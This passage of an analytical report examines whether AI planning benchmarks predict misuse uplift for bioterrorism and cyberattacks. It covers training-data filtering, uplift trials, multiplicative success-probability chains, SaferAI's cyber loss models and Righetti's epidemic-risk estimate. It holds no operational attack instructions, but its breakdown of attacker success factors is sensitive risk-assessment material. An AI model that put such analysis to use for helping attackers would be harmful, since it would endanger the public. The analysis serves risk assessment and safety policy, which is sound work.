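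GPT-5.4 also did poorly on the Mystery Blocksworld puzzles but well on biology. SecureBio gives it 57.2% on World-Class Bio, which tests rare specialist knowledge. The newer GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%, which was still higher than any model SecureBio had tested from other developers. GPT-5.4's biology score excludes the roughly 16% of questions it refused, and its puzzle score may understate its planning ability. Even so, the puzzle score would not have led anyone to expect expert-level knowledge of biology.

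A model that is good at one biology skill isn't always good at another either. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 reasoned well about biology in ABC-Bench but sometimes lost credit for simple mistakes, such as wrong indentation in a program.

These comparisons suggest that planning scores may be much worse at ranking models within a generation than across several years. But they are only the comparisons that happened to be available, and someone looking for pairs of models that planning scores and misuse-relevant performance rank the same way could probably find some. A proper comparison would run the same planning, knowledge and execution tests on every leading model released within a few months.

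### Removing knowledge and keeping general ability

Unlike correlations, experiments that change either hazardous knowledge or general ability and measure the other can show whether the two have to rise together. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models from scratch after removing text related to biological threats from the training data.

The strongest filter removed every document that contained at least two keywords from a list, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. A weaker version used the same filter in that stage, but in the final stage it sent flagged documents to a small language model and kept those the model classified as harmless. All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens, so differences in their results should come from the filtering.

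The filtered models had little of the knowledge that WMDP's biology section tests, but O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtering also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood. Li and colleagues removed such knowledge from models that were already trained, so O'Brien and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that a model can develop general ability without acquiring the hazardous knowledge.

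Neither experiment tested planning. O'Brien and colleagues used questions that need only one reply, and they skipped the usual instruction training because their models didn't need to be chatbots or agents. Removing biology texts probably leaves planning ability intact, since most of what a model needs for Blocksworld is unrelated to viruses. But small models like these would probably have been poor planners anyway, and the result might not hold for a leading agent whose skills depend more closely on one another.

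Planning and misuse-relevant performance are also less separate when a model can look things up. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use hazardous information if it appeared in the prompt, as it would if they had a search tool. A model with search depends less on what it remembers and more on its ability to find, understand and apply information. A planning or general ability score might therefore predict the uplift from a filtered model with a search tool better than a test of its knowledge would.

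Software can also raise a model's planning score without changing the model's knowledge. A classical planner raised GPT-5.4's score on Mystery Blocksworld, and a different harness raised Astra's on ARC-AGI-3, but neither change added to the model's knowledge of virology. Better software might still make a model more useful to someone carrying out a long project, but those tests didn't involve such a person.

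An experiment could vary planning ability and specialist knowledge separately. Researchers could take models with and without some safe specialist knowledge, give half of each group extra planning software, and have novices use them for a harmless laboratory task. If the planning software helped only when the model also had the knowledge, a planning score would be informative about misuse uplift only alongside a knowledge score.

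### The missing correlation with uplift

No study seems to have correlated planning scores directly with measured uplift, though one may exist, particularly in cyber. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) comes close to providing the planning scores such a study would need. It tests whether models can plan molecular cloning, the same kind of DNA assembly that most novices failed at in the Active Site trial. A simulator checks the plans, which makes the test far more relevant to biology than Blocksworld.

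But the benchmark doesn't measure whether a model's plans improve results in a laboratory. Each model also gets only one chance to respond, whereas a scientist could ask the model follow-up questions and tell it what went wrong. The simulator reports only the first error that would block a plan, so the results don't necessarily show whether the later steps would have worked.

Existing trials can't easily supply the uplift figures needed to compare planning with misuse-relevant performance. Chan and colleagues advise against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer analyses and laboratory work, and recommend measuring planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure separately. In Anthropic's expert trials, the ratio of biologists' scores with the model to scores without it was 1.97 for Opus 4.5 and 1.73 for the stronger Mythos Preview. A difference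 in the tasks or in the control group's skill could have produced this drop, so it may not reflect a decline in uplift.

Trials in which participants could use several models can't be matched to a single planning score, so a new study would have to test each model separately. Researchers would need about 86 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 between planning and uplift, after controlling for general ability. Even a partial correlation of 0.8 would require about 11 models, and random variation in each trial's results would raise both numbers.

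The answer could also depend on who participates in the study. SecureBio judged that GPT-5.5's tendency to withhold practical details probably limits how much it helps novices, but that experienced people might still benefit from its high-level research direction and its help in identifying where a project is likely to get stuck. If so, planning ability could matter a great deal for experts, and a study of novices would not detect this.

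## How does a benchmark score enter an estimate of misuse risk?

Without a measured correlation between planning scores and uplift, analysts who want to estimate risk have to build the estimate from parts. They divide a harmful project into steps, estimate the chance of success at each one, and ask which of those chances a better model would change. In the simplest version, every step has to work:

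P(success) = P(knowledge) × P(planning) × P(execution)

Take someone with a 0.3 chance of having the necessary knowledge, a 0.5 chance of making a workable plan and a 0.2 chance of carrying it out. The table shows what happens when a model raises one or two of these chances.

| Case | Knowledge | Planning | Execution | Overall | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.0% | – |
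| Better knowledge | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 9.0% | 3 times |
| Better planning | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 5.4% | 1.8 times |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 16.2% | 5.4 times |

Now suppose a published plan already gives the person a 0.95 chance of completing the planning step. Their overall chance of success is 5.7% without a model, and a model that planned perfectly would raise it only to 6.0%, a relative increase of about 5%. Planning scores could therefore rise from very low to perfect and hardly change the risk.

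Perfecting a step multiplies the overall probability of success by 1 divided by the step's current probability of success. The multiplier is 5 for execution at 0.2, 2 for planning at 0.5, and 1.05 for planning at 0.95. A benchmark score therefore deserves more weight when the step it measures has more room to improve. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) use a similar rule to save work in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They don't ask experts how AI would change a step that already succeeds at least 85% of the time, because perfecting it would raise overall success by at most about 18%.

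The same test result can imply very different amounts of uplift, depending on how often people succeed without the model. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group could write one, the model would raise the success rate at this step to 54%, which is 2.7 times as high. If 80% could, the model would raise it to 95%, which is less than 1.2 times as high.

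The other steps determine how many percentage points a gain in planning adds. Raising planning from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 2.4 points for the person in the table. For someone with knowledge at 0.9 and execution at 0.8, the same gain adds 29 points, from 36% to 65%. In both cases, the final percentage is 1.8 times the starting one.

In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI calculates that someone who must complete seven steps, with a 50% chance of success at each, has less than a 1% chance of finishing. She thinks AI helps with research and planning but much less with the physical steps, so the overall odds stay extremely low. Uplift could still be large as a ratio. Perfecting one of the seven steps would double the chance of finishing, and raising three of them to 90% would multiply it by nearly six, from 0.8% to 4.6%.

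### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Multiplying the average success rates for each step is accurate only if the steps are unrelated, and someone who does one difficult step well will often do the next well too. Suppose one person in ten has a 90% chance of success at each of three steps, and everyone else has a 10% chance. The average success rate at each step is 18%, and 0.18³ is about 0.6%. The actual share who complete all three steps is 7.4%, almost 13 times as high, because nearly all the successes come from the capable tenth.

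The product is correct if each rate covers only the people who reached that step, which in this example gives 18%, 50% and 82%. Righetti (2025) makes this correction in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research non-profit GovAI. He estimates how often people who could already do the laboratory work would overcome real-world obstacles, and sets that rate higher than he would for the general population.

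Steps can also be related because one model helps with all of them. If a new model multiplies the chance of success at each of the three steps by 1.5, the chance of overall success rises by a factor of about 3.4. The general capability factor makes such joint gains likely. An analyst who saw only the rise in the planning score might attribute the whole increase to planning, which contributed a factor of 1.5.

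The chain also allows only one attempt. If execution fails through bad luck and the person can try five times, the chance of at least one success rises from 20% to 67%, and the overall chance from 3% to 10%. With retries, perfect execution would multiply the overall chance by only 1.5, while perfect planning would still double it. But repeating a step doesn't help someone who has chosen the wrong materials, and most people eventually give up.

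Righetti estimates that about 32% of would-be attackers who put in one month of effort would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. His report also uses a survey of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters, run with the Forecasting Research Institute. The median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of building a known virus in a laboratory after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Most attackers would therefore quit before they had much chance of success, so a model that saved time could add more risk than one that only raised the eventual success rate. Good planning might well save time, but the three-step chain doesn't account for time saved.

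Finally, one skill can sometimes replace another. If an attacker can use either their own plan or a published one, the chance that at least one works is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

when the two are independent. With chances of 0.5 and 0.8, the result is 0.9. If a model raises the attacker's own planning to 0.9, the result is 0.98, so success rises by 9% instead of 80%. Murray and colleagues use this formula wherever attackers have several ways to complete a step.

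Substitution can also make planning more valuable, because a better planner may find a route that avoids the hardest manual work. If planning rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the new route also doubles execution to 0.4, overall success rises from 3% to 10.8%. A calculation that held execution constant would give only 5.4%.

### Weights for four kinds of user

The next table applies the chain to four kinds of user. All the numbers are invented.

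| User | Knowledge | Planning | Execution | Overall | With perfect planning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice following a known procedure | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 5.7% | 6.0% | 1.05 |
| Trained group | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 45% | 56% | 1.25 |
| Expert attempting something new | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 11% | 54% | 5 |
| Software agent acting alone | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 51% | 86% | 1.67 |

The novice's procedure already provides the plan, so a knowledge or troubleshooting score should count more than a planning score. This is consistent with Active Site's laboratory trial, in which far more novices chose the wrong DNA components than the wrong method.

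Members of a trained group can make up for one another's weaknesses. Chan and colleagues expect organised groups to turn information into operational capacity by pooling skills and infrastructure. The group has little room to improve at any one step in the table, so the gain measured by a single score can't multiply its success by much. But perfect planning still adds 11 points, compared with 0.3 for the novice, because the group can usually carry out a good plan.

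The fivefold gain is probably too high for the expert, even though planning has the most room to help when there is no published plan to follow. An expert's plan for something new often fails because nobody yet knows what works, and better planning can't supply the missing facts. Olvera makes this argument about biological design, where getting the data may require months or years of experiments. Chan and colleagues also expect specialists working in their own field to gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. Experts from neighbouring fields, they add, may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

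A planning score bears most directly on the estimate when an agent acts alone, because no person makes up for its weaknesses in planning. However, an evaluator can often test such an agent on the whole task, as AISI does with its cyber ranges. A range result already reflects the agent's planning, so there is less need to estimate planning separately.

### Is finding a good plan enough?

The novice's 0.95 rests on the disputed assumption that someone with a good procedure needs little further planning. There is a strong case that retrieval is enough. Most attackers would probably copy a method that has worked before, with its steps already in order. They would still have to find it, understand it and fill in what its writer left out. Language models can help with all of this even if they are bad at puzzles, because a model can know about plans without being able to assemble them, a distinction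 Kambhampati draws.

Righetti's interviews offer some support. Experts who thought novices could do the laboratory work pointed to detailed online documentation, including videos. They also said that procedures have become simpler since the 1980s and 1990s, when many claims about tacit knowledge originated. Models also gave good answers to questions that virologists had written to be obscure to outsiders. If these experts are right, there is no reason to be reassured by low planning scores or alarmed by rising ones.

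Those who see adaptive planning as the bottleneck argue that some steps of a published procedure will fail in a new laboratory, and the user must then decide whether to repeat the failed step, go back further or change the method. Olvera points out that biological materials spoil at different rates and that every check takes time and carries risk, but someone who skips a check may discover the failure only three steps later. A person with all the right facts could still run out of time or materials by making these decisions badly. On this view, 0.95 is the chance that the plan works for the person who wrote it, while the user's chance of adapting it successfully might be 0.3.

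The control group in Active Site's trial is evidence against the simplest version of the retrieval view. Its members could look up methods for eight weeks, but only 6.6% finished the core tasks. However, much of what they lacked may have been diagnostic or manual skill, so their failures don't show that planning was what they were missing either.

A study that graded attack plans is also hard to interpret. Chan and colleagues describe a RAND exercise, published in the early years of chatbots, that found no statistically significant difference in viability between plans made with and without language models. The models of the time may not have planned well enough to help. That is more likely than the internet already supplying adequate plans, because in Righetti's account internet-only teams scored 3.5 out of 9, labelled "problematic" on the grading scale, which left plenty of room for improvement.

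If adaptation is the bottleneck, ARC-AGI-3, long-horizon agent benchmarks and troubleshooting tests are better guides to it than Blocksworld.

### Turning cyber scores into losses

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has published the most detailed attempt to connect benchmark scores to harm. Murray and colleagues built nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. Each estimates an annual loss:

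expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

The chance of success is a chain based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 kinds of tactic. A benchmark score enters in four stages:

1. The researchers estimate every factor for a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help, mostly from incident data covering the previous two or three years.
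2. They rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and represent an AI system by the hardest task it can solve.
3. Experts estimate each factor for attackers who have such a system. For a step in the chain, they assume that the previous step succeeded.
4. A computer draws thousands of values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them to get a distribution of losses.

The scores come from Cybench, which has 40 isolated hacking challenges, and BountyBench, which has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them. The experts' task in the third stage is demanding. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, explains that a risk model often has tens of factors, each needing an estimate at five levels of capability. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and the nine who agreed to take part covered only one scenario, a ransomware attack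 on a small business. They gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them.

For the other scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five imaginary experts. On the ransomware scenario, its estimates of success probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average. But its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were as much as 70% lower, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's. The human estimates had problems too. One expert apparently overlooked the starting value and gave a figure a third as large, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability.

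With the AI systems of October 2025, estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios but fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. In its explanations, Claude mentioned AI tools slowing skilled attackers down or misleading them. But part of the fall was probably an artefact, because Claude often replaced a wide, lopsided range with a narrower, more symmetrical one, which lowered the average.

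Phishing had the largest estimated increase, although neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests the ability to deceive people. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked a suitable benchmark for this, so the phishing estimate seems to depend more on Claude's general assumptions about AI than on results from either benchmark.

The researchers divide the credit for an increase by comparing the logarithms of each factor's gain. In the first table of this section, knowledge tripled and planning rose 1.8 times, so knowledge would get 65% of the credit and planning 35%. Across the nine scenarios, no factor was consistently the most important. Within the chain, the steps with the largest gains tended to be getting into a network, running malicious code and causing the final damage.

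Planning has no step of its own in these chains. The two preparatory tactics, gathering information and acquiring resources, sometimes have a success rate of 100%, because an attacker who failed at them would never launch the attack. Better planning at that stage would then appear as more attempted attacks. Elsewhere in the chain, it affects the estimate only if an expert thinks it would help with a particular tactic. The two dozen benchmarks that Murray and colleagues reviewed were all about cybersecurity, and none were planning puzzles.

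They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and there are other reasons for caution. The calculation assumes that attackers have full access to a model's dangerous abilities, so it leaves out refusals. It also treats each step as a complete success or failure. The AI systems it represents are a year old. The models that have since completed AISI's ranges may be closer to its other setting, in which AI reliably solves every task in both benchmarks and estimated risk was generally much higher.

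### An estimate for bioterrorism

Righetti asks how likely one person or a very small group is to deliberately start an epidemic. He multiplies the number of people with enough money by the shares who could do the laboratory work, who could overcome real-world obstacles and who want to try. He then multiplies the result by the chance that an attack leads to an epidemic and by the number of deaths the epidemic would cause.

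In his main scenario, AI lets an extra 10% of science graduates complete the laboratory work within three months. The table gives his central estimates, with an arrow where AI changes them. The last row is the product of the others.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
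| Would overcome real-world obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks expected per century | 0.6 → 1.2 | 0.2 → 3.4 | 0.1 → 1.0 |

Righetti gives each attack a 20% chance of causing an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. In his full simulation, the annual chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% without AI to about 1% with it (90% range 0.15% to 13%), and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

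Righetti assumes that people without a PhD would be twice as likely to try if AI gave them a better chance. No benchmark measures this effect. Without this assumption, the central estimates in the table imply that risk would rise about fourfold instead of sevenfold.

The scenario also includes a direct measure of planning. A panel of national security judges would have to give AI-assisted attack plans an average of 7 out of 9, twice what RAND's internet-only teams scored. The share of people who overcome real-world obstacles still doesn't change, because Righetti assumes that better plans roughly offset the lower average ability of the much larger group who can now do the laboratory work. Without the better plans, that share would presumably have fallen, so planning matters in his scenario even though the table shows no gain from it.

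The laboratory estimate uses the result of an uplift trial, not a VCT score, so an analyst who has only a VCT score must first guess what the trial result would be. Active Site's trial is the closest example. The upper end of its interval for uplift on the core tasks was about 7 points, below the 10 in Righetti's scenario, though the trial lasted eight weeks instead of the scenario's three months.

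Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimates. Their median probabilities were 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. But they had read a draft with Righetti's own figures, so their agreement supports the estimates less than independent answers would. In the larger survey, whose participants hadn't seen his figures, estimates of laboratory success differed by several orders of magnitude.

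The report's summary tables describe the row on real-world obstacles as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but the calculation uses those percentages as success rates. The figure for people without a PhD is 33% in one table and 26% in others. These discrepancies are small compared with the uncertainty about how many people would try, which Righetti had to infer mostly from rare events such as assassination attempts.

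### What developers count

AI developers usually follow if-then rules instead of calculating risk in this way. Murray and colleagues explain that a developer adds safeguards once tests show that a model has reached a certain level of capability. They object that this approach doesn't show how much risk the safeguards remove or how several capabilities combine.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets the company's thresholds, defines the severe harm it aims to prevent as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Righetti's 12,000 additional expected deaths a year would fit the first part of that definition. But a developer still has to decide which test results would make such harm likely enough to act on.

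For biology, OpenAI and Anthropic use question sets such as VCT, and Anthropic's system cards also report trials in which experts write plans. For cyber, Anthropic's system cards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5 report Cybench scores, and OpenAI worked with Irregular on tests of multi-stage attacks. Planning affects these results only as part of a larger task, since none of the tests is a planning puzzle.

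SecureBio came closer to judging planning separately when it tested GPT-5.5 before release. Three biologists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours talking with the model. They found that its experimental plans resembled ambitious postdoctoral projects. Partly for this reason, SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern.
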